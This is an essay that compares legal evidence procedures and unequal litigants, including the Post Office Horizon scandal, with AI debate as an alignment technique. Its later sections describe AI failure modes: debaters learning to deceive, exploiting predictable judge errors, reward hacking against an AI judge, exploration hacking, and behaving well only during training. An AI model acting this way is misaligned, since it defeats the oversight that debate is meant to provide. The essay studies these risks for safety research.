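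The panel also answered only the question it received. Regulators later linked some textured implants to a rare lymphoma, a different kind of disease from those at issue in the litigation. The answer came late. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995, before either panel existed. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001), in *Neutral Science Panels*, call the panels a marked departure from the usual way of presenting testimony, and such panels have remained rare. A two-year inquiry by four scientists may be worth the trouble when it bears on thousands of claims, but the owners of one collapsed footbridge could not expect one.

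### One expert for both sides, or both experts at once

England adopted a cheaper compromise in its civil procedure rules of 1999. A judge can direct the parties to share a single joint expert, whom both sides instruct and normally pay jointly. If they cannot agree on a person, the court can choose. Each side may send the expert written questions about the report. Even an expert who works for one party has an overriding duty to help the court.

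In the bridge case, a joint engineer would save the cost of a second and stop the parties from shopping for favourable experts. But the town would face the familiar problem if the engineer favoured the firm's method. English judges have allowed for this since *Daniels v Walker* (2000), in which the Court of Appeal held that a party with good reasons to doubt a joint report may be able to get its own expert. The judge can refuse if that would cost too much for the sums at stake.

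An early official review of the rules concluded that single joint experts appeared to be working well and had probably made litigation less adversarial and encouraged earlier settlement. These findings concern the cost and hostility of litigation. They don't show that decisions improved, because a joint expert who was confidently wrong would also encourage early settlement.

Australian courts and tribunals still let each side call its own experts but changed how they testify. In concurrent evidence, often called hot-tubbing, the experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. At the hearing they sit together while the judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time. The experts can question each other, and then the lawyers ask their own questions. When the firm's engineer says that salt water must have corroded through the steel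 in eleven years, the town's engineer can reply at once, and the judge can ask both of them which measurement would settle it.

In ordinary cross-examination, a lawyer who learned the subject for the case questions the expert. Concurrent evidence lets another expert ask the questions, and an expert may be less willing to defend an extreme position to a colleague's face. A 2005 evaluation by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal found that its members generally thought the method made competing opinions easier to compare. The legal scholar Gary Edmond has criticised such claims for relying mostly on judges' impressions and an idealised picture of how scientists behave. The lawyers still choose the experts, and a fluent expert may outtalk a better one. A clearer discussion may make judges more accurate, or it may only make them more confident.

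### A court for scientific disputes

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz took the opposite approach in 1967, keeping advocates and cross-examination but replacing the lay factfinder. In the science court that he and others developed, each side in a policy dispute would appoint advocates to list the scientific facts it relied on. The other side could accept or contest each statement. Only contested statements would go to a hearing, where the judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would publish findings of fact but make no policy recommendations.

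Kantrowitz wanted judges who knew enough science to follow the argument but had not already taken sides. The breast-implant panel was based on the same idea, except that its members included specialists in the relevant fields. Listing the facts would narrow a large controversy to a few disputed statements, as AI debate is supposed to do.

The critics had objected that scientific facts do not separate cleanly from political choices, and this became a problem in practice. In the late 1970s, the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to settle a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides could not agree on its terms. No government established a permanent science court, so there are no results to assess.

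### Evidence produced by machines

American rule-makers have spent more than three years on the newer problem of what to do when the "expert" is an AI system. If an engineer relies on an AI program to estimate corrosion, the judge can examine the program's reliability under Rule 702. But a party might instead call a technician who typed in the question and printed the answer but knows nothing about how the program works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that witness.

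Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the same reliability requirements to the output itself. The committee published it for comment in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commentators thought that "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a category. They disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it, and a few thought there was not yet a problem to solve.

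On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman sets out a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produces reliable results. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. This exception is sensible because a measured error rate is better evidence of reliability than an expert's explanation of a system that nobody fully understands. The draft note to judges acknowledges that the opponent cannot cross-examine the system, and suggests warning juries that its output may be wrong.

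The rule has since made little visible progress. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium to consider, among other things, whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as moving towards shelving the AI project. As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force.

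The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, which Solum (2026) highly recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating in court what another person said, though it has many exceptions. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The committee had thought the rule a poor fit because it exists to make speakers available for cross-examination, and an AI process cannot be cross-examined. Bellin argues that the hearsay framework is well suited to sorting the AI statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude.

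The committee is also considering forged evidence, which matters for the economists' models because many of them assume that parties can hide evidence but not fake it. Under a working draft of Rule 901(c), a party that calls a recording an AI fabrication would first have to present some evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not genuine. The committee sees no urgent need for the rule because only fifteen judges in a national survey reported a dispute over a deepfake, but judges can only report forgeries that somebody challenged. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, recounts that an informant's fabricated recording led to a federal indictment in Texas, though nobody has established that AI produced the recording. At the committee's October meeting, an OpenAI policy lawyer said she did not expect any scientific method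 to detect AI images reliably.

### Borrowing the rules for AI debate

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes applying the law of evidence to AI debate. It argues that trials are among the few high-stakes debates, and that they aim at truth more than parliamentary or electoral debates do. Most of the detailed rules of evidence are exceptions to the general principle that relevant evidence is admissible, and many exist because factfinders make predictable mistakes. The rules may therefore record centuries of experience with arguments that mislead people. Developers could train AI debaters not to use such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the debate judge sees the transcript.

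A commenter on the post questioned whether the rules had evolved towards truth. The rules might have come to serve the legal system's purposes better, but truth is only one of those purposes, and the people who changed the rules could have been wrong about what misleads a jury. The post's author replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated goal and explains most of them. The exceptions, such as attorney-client privilege, are few, and courts interpret them narrowly.

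The author is probably right about what the rules are for, but the reply doesn't answer the commenter's second doubt, because a rule meant to help courts find the truth can fail to do so. Courts almost never learn which verdicts were wrong, so a bad rule of evidence can go unnoticed for a long time. The committee found widespread misuse of Rule 609 only by reading the cases.

Some rules would also be much easier to transfer to AI debate than others. A mediator could enforce a ban on repetition, or a requirement to quote a document accurately, without understanding the dispute. Such rules might help against a debater who keeps raising alarming points until the judge stops listening, the tactic that worried Kovařík and Carey. A rule against unreliable reasoning would be harder to transfer, because the mediator would have to recognise such reasoning on a subject that the debate judge cannot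 follow. A mediator able to do that could perhaps judge the debate.

Any ban can also hurt the honest side. Excluding a debater's record of past lies, like excluding a defendant's earlier convictions, might stop a judge from overreacting to it, but would also remove useful evidence if the debater really does lie often. AI developers can find out which effect is larger by running the same debates with and without the rule, on questions with known answers, and counting how often the judge is right.

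## What happens when one side can spend more than the other?

Rules of evidence apply only to evidence that someone has found and can afford to present. In the bridge case, the firm may have an insurer's backing and engineers on staff, while the town could not afford to keep its drains clear.

Economists often model a lawsuit as a contest in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. A simple version also takes account of the merits. Let *m* be a side's chance of winning when both sides make equal efforts. If that side makes effort *a* and its opponent makes effort *b*, its chance of winning is

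*ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

Suppose the town has the better case, with *m* at 0.7. If the firm puts in three times the town's effort, the town's chance of winning falls from 70 per cent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44 per cent. If the town then triples its own effort, its chance returns to 70 per cent, though both sides are now making three times the effort. Two copies of the same AI system would presumably make equal efforts, but litigants rarely do. The formula is only an illustration, and effort may matter more or less than this in real courts.

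Unequal effort can affect who wins much more than it affects accuracy. Suppose the firm always makes three times the town's effort, each side is in the right half the time, and whichever is in the right has an *m* of 0.7. The town wins 44 per cent of the cases it should win, and the firm wins 87.5 per cent of those it should win. The court is therefore right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if the efforts were equal, but most of its errors now go against the town.

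### Nine readings against one

Unequal money also distorts the evidence. In the earlier example, a court took the midpoint between the extreme corrosion readings that the two sides chose, and both sides had the same ten readings to choose from. Suppose instead that the firm can afford nine readings and reports the highest, while the town can afford only one and has to report it. Each reading is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the right answer is still 0.5.

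The highest of nine such readings averages 0.9 and a single reading averages 0.5, so the court's midpoint averages 0.7, even though every reading is genuine and the court has treated both sides identically. A court that knew about the nine readings could correct for them by subtracting 0.2, but parties seldom volunteer how many tests they ran or how many engineers they consulted before choosing one.

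In this example, helping the poorer side works better than restraining the richer one. If the town could afford four readings, its lowest would average 0.2 and the midpoint would fall to 0.55. Limiting the firm to four readings while the town still had one would lower the midpoint only to 0.65.

### What the parties choose to spend

The amount each side spends also depends on how much the judge relies on what the parties present. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats procedure as a sliding scale. The judge's own findings decide a share *w* of the award, and the parties divide the rest in proportion to their efforts. If two equally placed litigants dispute a sum *V*, each spends until another dollar would bring in only a dollar more, and together they spend

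(1 − *w*)*V* / 2

In a purely adversarial system, where *w* is zero, the two sides together spend half the amount in dispute. In a $4 million dispute, that is $1 million each. If the judge's findings decided half the award, each side would spend $500,000. More is wasted when more parties compete for the same award, and five rival claimants in a purely adversarial system would together spend 80 per cent of its value. Parisi compares this spending to advertising by two competing firms, which mostly cancels out.

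Some of the spending does inform the court, so Parisi concludes that the best procedure usually gives weight to both the parties' efforts and the judge's own findings. The judge's findings should count for more when courts are good at investigating or when litigation is expensive for the parties. He also suggests that giving less weight to the parties' efforts would help people who cannot afford a good advocate. This seems plausible, but the two litigants in his model are identical, so the model does not show how much it would help.

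His formula can be adapted to a case where one side has limited money. Suppose the $4 million dispute is purely adversarial and the town can raise only $100,000. The firm does best by spending about $532,000, which lets it keep 84 per cent of the disputed sum. Total spending is about $632,000, less than a third of the $2 million that two rich litigants would have spent. A trial may therefore cost less because one side could not afford to contest it fully.

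In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) present a model in which achieving a given level of justice always costs society less under adversarial procedure. They still think inquisitorial procedure may be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation. Under adversarial procedure, spending depends mainly on private wealth, which can lead to large inequalities and a poor level of justice. State control helps only if the state pays for enough investigation, and legal aid budgets give some reason to doubt that it would.

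### Doctors and patients in Lausanne

*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) tested a related model on 234 students in Lausanne. In each round, one participant played a doctor and another a patient. The doctor could pay to be careful, which cut the risk of an injury from 50 to 10 per cent. An injury cost the patient 100 points, and the patient could sue for that amount. Each side then secretly chose how much to spend on persuading the judge, a computer that generally ruled for the higher spender.

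The computer gave a head start to whichever side was in the right, either a careful doctor or a careless doctor's patient. The head start was 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version. The larger head start represented a judge who finds out more of the truth unaided.

When the parties went straight to trial, they spent an average of 53.1 points each in the adversarial version and 40.6 in the inquisitorial one. Two adversarial litigants therefore spent about 106 points between them fighting over 100. In other rounds the parties could settle first, and they did so in 51.0 per cent of adversarial cases and 43.5 per cent of inquisitorial ones. Those who failed to settle spent more at trial than parties who had gone straight there, averaging 74.6 points each in the adversarial version and 50.9 in the inquisitorial one. The failed negotiation may have made them angry,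 or the people who refuse to settle may also be the ones who fight hardest.

Doctors who could not settle were careful 56.0 per cent of the time in the inquisitorial version and 44.6 per cent in the adversarial one, but the difference was not statistically significant once Guerra and colleagues accounted for the cost of care. The side in the right also won more often in the inquisitorial version. This is poor evidence that real inquisitorial courts are more accurate, because the experimenters gave that side a larger head start in that version. The spending results are more informative because the participants chose how much to spend.

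Everyone started each round with 300 points, so the experiment did not test unequal wealth, but its rules suggest what would happen. If a careful doctor had only 15 points to spend, a patient could win by spending more than 35 points in the adversarial version, but would need to spend more than 85 in the inquisitorial one. A judge who can see the merits without the parties' help protects a poor litigant who is in the right, but a judge who investigated and got the merits wrong would give the same protection to the side in the wrong.

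### Litigants who keep coming back

Large organisations have advantages in court besides wealth. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and landlords, from "one-shotters", such as an injured driver or a tenant facing eviction. Repeat players know what to expect, can write the contract or form that later becomes evidence, and get to know the court's staff. They can accept losing one case if it helps them win others. They can also settle cases that might set an unfavourable precedent and fight those likely to set a favourable one.

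Experience also makes each dollar go further. If the firm in the contest formula gets three times as much useful work per dollar as the town, the two will choose to spend the same amount, but the town's chance of winning will still fall from 70 per cent to 44. In his article, subtitled "Speculations on the Limits of Legal Change", Galanter argues about how the advantage works but does not measure it. Repeat players win more often in many courts, but they also choose which cases to bring, so their record may partly reflect stronger cases.

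Comparing people who hired good lawyers with people who did not has the same problem. A fair comparison needs something close to random assignment, which Philadelphia has had since 1993. The city assigns every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit public defender, and judges appoint private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, followed 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005.

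The public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs, and had investigators and their own budget for experts. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but did not, defence lawyers typically spent 436 hours, at about $97 an hour. At that rate, $2,000 would have bought about 21 hours.

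Many defendants changed lawyers, often because the Defender Association had once represented a witness. Only 59 per cent of those assigned to it still had a public defender at their formal arraignment, while 16 per cent of those first assigned to appointed lawyers had switched to one. The assignment therefore raised a defendant's chance of having a public defender by only 44 percentage points. To estimate the effect of actually having one, Anderson and Heaton essentially divided the difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.44. For example, 26.2 per cent of those first assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5 per cent of those assigned to public defenders. Dividing this gap of 6.7 points by 0.44 gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points from having a public defender.

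After adjusting for the charges and the defendants' records, they estimated that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62 per cent and expected time in prison by 24 per cent. They also estimated a 19 per cent reduction in murder convictions, but this result is less certain. Before adjustment, the two groups' murder conviction rates were 56.5 and 54.3 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and the adjusted estimate is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

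Public defenders made no clear difference to whether a defendant was convicted of something. Their clients pleaded guilty much more often than those of appointed lawyers, apparently to lesser charges. Appointed lawyers had little reason to negotiate, because they received a fixed fee for preparation but another $400 for each full day of trial. The study therefore measures the effects of incentives and organisation as well as money.

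### A better result or a more accurate one

Anderson and Heaton had no independent record of who was guilty of murder, so they could not tell whether the results of appointed lawyers or public defenders were closer to the truth. Appointed lawyers may have let juries convict defendants of murder when they were guilty only of manslaughter, or public defenders may have won overly lenient outcomes for murderers.

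We can still learn something about accuracy from the random assignment. Since a rotating list decided which lawyer each defendant got, roughly the same share of each group should have deserved a murder conviction. If public defenders cut the murder conviction rate by 19 per cent, or 11 percentage points, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 11 points, whatever the correct conviction rate was. Anderson and Heaton call the lawyer's influence "noise", because under nearly every theory of punishment the result should depend on what the defendant did.

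Some cases had two defendants, one with a public defender and one with an appointed lawyer, so the police work and most of the witnesses were the same. In 89 such cases, 25 defendants with public defenders were acquitted of all charges, compared with 16 of those with appointed lawyers. Co-defendants can differ in guilt, but there is no obvious reason the less guilty one would more often get the public defender.

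### When more help made no difference

Randomised studies of legal aid in civil cases have had more mixed results. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports a trial at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. The bureau had more requests than it could handle from people in disputes over unemployment benefits, so a lottery decided which of 207 claimants were offered help. Of those offered help, 76 per cent won their hearings, compared with 72 per cent of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers' preferred estimate of the true effect ranged from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 9.

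The offer delayed decisions by about two weeks, probably because the students needed time to prepare. As a result, some claimants who would have won anyway waited longer for their money.

This does not show that representation is useless. About 39 per cent of the people without an offer apparently found a representative elsewhere, which narrowed the contrast between the groups. The people who called the bureau may also have been unusually capable. Among those appealing against a refusal of benefits, 65 per cent won without an offer from the bureau, compared with 47 per cent of such claimants across Massachusetts. The hearings may also have been easy enough to manage alone.

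*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports a second trial, which compared two levels of help for people facing eviction in a Massachusetts Housing Court. One group was offered a lawyer for the whole case and received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time. The other got a lawyer only for negotiation and mediation on the day of the hearing, which took about 1.7 hours. Both groups had also been taught how to fill in the court forms or had met a lawyer. Seven times as much legal work had no detectable effect on who kept their home or what they paid. But the trial had only 184 cases, so it could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

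In a companion trial in an ordinary District Court, about two thirds of the people offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about a third of those who received only limited help.

Slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy describe the District Court lawyers as aggressive and confrontational. In the Housing Court, by contrast, litigants went straight to a housing specialist employed by the court, who investigated, predicted how the case would go and pressed both sides to settle. Only seven of the 137 cases that reached litigation there had a hearing with evidence.

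Greiner and colleagues point to a similar contrast in a 1972 study of juvenile courts by Vaughan Stapleton and Lee Teitelbaum. In one court, offering a lawyer cut the rate of delinquency findings from 56 to 40 per cent. In the other, where the judge dominated informal proceedings, the offer made no noticeable difference.

These contrasts fit Parisi's prediction that the parties' efforts matter less as the judge does more. But two pairs of courts are not much evidence, because the lawyers and the cases differed too. Lawyers may also make no difference either because the judge finds the truth without them or because the judge will not listen to them. In the second juvenile court, for example, Stapleton and Teitelbaum thought that the judges discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights, such as the right to confront witnesses.

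### The Post Office and its computer

Britain's Post Office scandal involved almost every kind of inequality between litigants. The state-owned Post Office runs most of its branches through self-employed sub-postmasters. From 1999 it gave them an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu operated. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make it up. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself, so it was the investigator and prosecutor as well as the supposed victim.

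Fujitsu held the full record of what happened in each branch and kept a log of known errors. A sub-postmaster could print only limited reports, which showed that money was missing but usually not why. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years.

The law made this imbalance worse. Until 2000, an English prosecutor who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body, which thought it burdensome. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that Horizon worked, and the best evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's files.

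Lee Castleton could not afford a lawyer when the Post Office sued him for a shortfall of about £26,000, so he represented himself at the High Court. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show that they were wrong, and ruled against him in 2007. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt. The Post Office used the same accounting system, Horizon, in thousands of branches, so a judgment that Horizon was reliable was worth far more to it than £26,000. The debt alone would not have justified spending more than ten times its value to recover it.

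Lack of money does not explain every case. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had lawyers and a computer expert at her trial for theft in 2010. Her expert could suggest ways Horizon might have failed, but her lawyers repeatedly asked for data and did not get all they wanted. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a note about a bug that had affected the accounts of dozens of branches. The defence never saw it. The jury heard Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, defend the system. It convicted Misra, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

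In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins, in his evidence for its prosecutions, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020. Jenkins has said that he did not intend to mislead anyone and that nobody properly explained an expert's duties to him.

Others never had a trial. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Its own investigator had found no evidence of theft.

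### What changed when the sub-postmasters sued together

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, organised a group claim that eventually had 555 members. A litigation funder paid for it in return for a share of any winnings. With that money, the claimants could hire experienced lawyers and give their expert, Jason Coyne, enough time to study the system. Suing as a group also made it much harder to argue that each shortfall was one person's theft or carelessness.

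The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the error log, but the claimants pressed for it and obtained it, along with thousands of records of individual faults. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, testified about remote access to branch accounts. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser rejected the Post Office's denials, which he called "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat", and ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that its early version had not been reliable.

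The Post Office case was still adversarial, so it supports the view that having each side test the other's claims works when both have the money and the documents. But the litigation was expensive. Lawyers and funders took about £46 million of the £57.75 million settlement, which left the claimants with roughly £20,000 each. Many had lost far more. The government later set up compensation schemes, which had paid out more than £1 billion by the middle of 2025.

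The judgment also gave convicted people the evidence they had lacked. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra, and held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible. Hundreds of other people had not appealed, some because they no longer trusted the courts. Parliament therefore passed an act in 2024 quashing all remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without examining each case. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people, but judged it better than leaving many innocent people convicted.

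### The inquiry and the presumption

A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, compelled the Post Office and Fujitsu to produce documents and questioned their staff in public, which no individual defendant could do. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. It found that some Post Office employees had known, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams left the causes of the scandal and the responsibility for it to a later volume.

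In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers. Restoring the old rule for all computer evidence would be costly, because almost every modern case includes texts, emails or phone records. The ministry suggested separating these routine records from evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's calculation that money was missing. Two months later it began consulting on closer regulation of organisations that bring their own prosecutions.

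In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer and legal specialists proposed a narrower reform, under which anyone relying on computer evidence would first have to disclose the system's known errors, audits and record of changes. A company that runs a system as large as Horizon ought to have these records already, so producing them should cost it much less than proving a fault from outside would cost a defendant.

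## How does AI debate differ from a trial?

Unlike the Post Office and the sub-postmasters, AI debaters can be equally matched, because a developer can use the same model for both sides, as Irving and colleagues recommend. The order of speaking can still favour one debater. Irving and colleagues suggest having both speak at once, running each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side a head start, as in the game of Go. The evidence on unequal litigants is therefore probably too pessimistic when applied to AI debate.

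But even when debaters are equally skilled, a true answer can be harder to defend than a false one. In the earlier contest formula, even the side with the better case was more likely to lose once its opponent made three times the effort. If a true answer takes three times as many words to defend as a false one, and both debaters have the same word limit, the honest debater is at the same disadvantage as the poorer litigant. Courts face this problem too, so their record is still relevant.

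Two copies of one model also share blind spots, as experts trained to the same flawed standards do. If the model misunderstands corrosion, both copies will probably agree about it, and the judge may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

### Choosing a side

A defence lawyer cannot switch sides when the evidence favours the prosecution. In the 2018 design for AI debate, debaters choose their own answers and may both give the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding a debater specifically for fooling the judge, since that would amount to training it to deceive.

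AI debaters that can choose which answers to defend will choose whichever answers win. If dishonest advocates often beat honest ones, these debaters will learn to lie, so freedom of choice may not remove one of the main problems of the courtroom, the skilled advocate with a bad case. Contests with assigned sides are therefore a useful test of whether freedom of choice would lead to honesty. For this reason, Irving and colleagues made one player lie in their experiment with handwritten digits, and many later experiments also assign sides.

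In some newer training methods, only one side chooses its position. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe work at Google DeepMind in which one AI proposes a solution to a mathematics problem and a second, the critic, always argues that it is wrong. (In RLAIF, an AI model supplies the feedback for training.) They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues for the client regardless of guilt. They would consider the debate to be working correctly even if the critic lied, because developers later use only the first AI's opening answer. Evidence from courts is a closer guide to this design than to the 2018 one. The critic learned some crude advocacy, such as using capital letters and insisting that a flaw was catastrophic, and they had to limit the length of its statements to stop it from misleading the judge.

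### Losing on a single point

A jury weighs all the evidence together, but a debater can win by refuting one of its opponent's points. At Sally Clark's first appeal, the judges accepted criticisms of the 1 in 73 million figure and upheld her convictions on the other evidence. Under the debate rule, the prosecution would have lost once the defence discredited the figure. That would have been better for Clark, but the same rule could defeat a sound case because of one overconfident mistake.

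The rule also helps only if judges follow it. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered, so experienced human judges may have to unlearn the habit of penalizing this. The precedent from courts is discouraging, since even professional judges often failed to disregard evidence they knew was inadmissible.

Several common objections to AI debate overlook this rule, as an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates. A forum user wrote that if you travelled back to 1800 and tried to convince someone that you had played the video game Fortnite that day, you would have to explain electricity, computers and the internet while an equally well-informed opponent contradicted you. Shah replied that the listener would not need to understand all of this, because the opponent has to choose one claim to attack. If it attacks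 the existence of electricity, the debate might depend on whether two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other, which the listener can check. If the opponent loses that point and tries to move to another, it loses the debate.

The author withdrew this objection and the worry that simple false explanations would beat complicated true ones. Shah had pointed out that the opponent could name an error in the simple explanation. The author also mostly dropped objections about lazy or biased judges, because the people judging these debates would be trying to learn whether their own AI system was safe.

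They disagreed about deception for longer. Suppose accepted physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. A debater who argues within accepted physics will sound more plausible at first, while an honest one needs time to expose the inconsistencies in accepted physics. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward deception in this case. They eventually agreed that debate depends on the 2018 paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Shah's replies make this claim more plausible when the judge checks the final point carefully, which the judge at Drew Whitley's trial did not do.

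### Testing the judges

Unlike courts, AI developers can have people judge debates on questions with known answers and keep the most accurate judges. Irving and colleagues also suggest using a majority vote, changing the instructions, training judges, and identifying the kinds of questions that people judge badly. During a debate, the developer can ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge keeps changing sides over the last few statements, the debate has not settled the question.

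The jurors and magistrate judges in the earlier experiments had not passed any such test, so the results may underestimate how well carefully chosen judges could do. But developers can test judges only on questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer. A person who judges mathematical debates well may be much worse at judging whether a research plan is safe. Where developers can't test judges, they are in much the same position as courts.

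A debate can also end without an answer, whereas a court has to decide for one side, using the standard of proof when the evidence is weak. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In their holiday example, a debater might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. The opponent could defeat this argument by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Courts make some errors only because they have to decide, and debate could avoid errors of that kind.

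### When verdicts teach the debaters

In a criminal court, a wrong verdict harms somebody directly. In debate training, each verdict matters mainly for what it teaches the debaters.

Suppose two judges each decide 90 of 100 debates correctly. The first errs at random, with a 10 per cent chance of error on every question. Honest answers win nine times out of ten on each question, so training favours honesty, and the debaters may learn to answer all 100 correctly. The second judge is always wrong on the ten questions that involve statistics. A false answer always wins on those questions, so training teaches the debaters to give it.

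The predictable errors of courts are therefore more relevant to AI debate than their overall error rate. An AI system could learn through training to exploit weaknesses like those of jurors who rely on credentials when testimony is complex, or judges who confuse two probabilities. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a single AI against an AI judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the AI's real accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Adding an opponent reduced this problem. Trial lawyers also learn what persuades juries, but an AI system can train on far more verdicts than any lawyer sees. The court record may therefore understate how much damage a predictable weakness would do in AI debate.

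Irving and colleagues also describe a possible training cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose for a while to a debater that starts lying again. Lawyers are unlikely to forget this skill because they continue to encounter lies in their work.

### What debate must achieve beyond correct verdicts

A developer would need more than an excellent judge to make an AI system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else the developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In the paper's example, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take a human a week or two, and sends back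 something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. When the system plays that well, its answers are wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small when the company puts the system to use.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

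The accuracy of courts bears mostly on the second claim. The first could fail even with a perfect judge if a model avoided trying certain winning arguments so that training would not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument throughout training to keep people from learning about it. The nearest courtroom parallel is the subcontractor whom neither side calls as a witness. UK AISI, the British government institute behind the sketch, says that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

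The third claim could fail if the model behaved well only during training, so in the sketch the company keeps judging and retraining it while it works. The fourth claim depends on how many mistakes it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the system takes 500 actions before each reset and errs in 1 per cent of them, or about 5. This error rate may be tolerable if sabotaging the research would take 50 bad actions, even if each error does as much harm as it can, but not if a single bad action is enough. A criminal court could not defend its errors in this way, because imprisoning even one innocent person is unacceptable.

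UK AISI does not think current techniques can support a strong case of this kind. It expects getting good enough human judgments to be one of the hardest parts, because random errors should average out during training but systematic ones will not. It also suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. This resembles Rule 403 and carries the same risk of excluding something useful.

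### Safeguards that a debate may lack

Courts can compel a party to disclose evidence. Debaters who see the same material have less need for this, but developers could force much more disclosure than any court. Irving and colleagues propose giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. This would be like letting a lawyer read opposing counsel's private notes. They expect this access to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. A debater who discovered a lie would still have to convince a judge who cannot read the activations.

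Witnesses who lie in court risk punishment for perjury. A debater caught lying loses the debate, and Irving and colleagues would have judges punish exposed deception even if this leaves the original question unanswered. A small fine for lying worked well in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment because the experimenters could detect every lie, but a debate judge can punish only the lies that the opponent exposes.

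Lawyers and experts also have professional duties, while an AI debater has only the duties its developers train into it. This difference may matter less than it seems, because prosecutors and experts hired by the parties have often failed to meet their duties.

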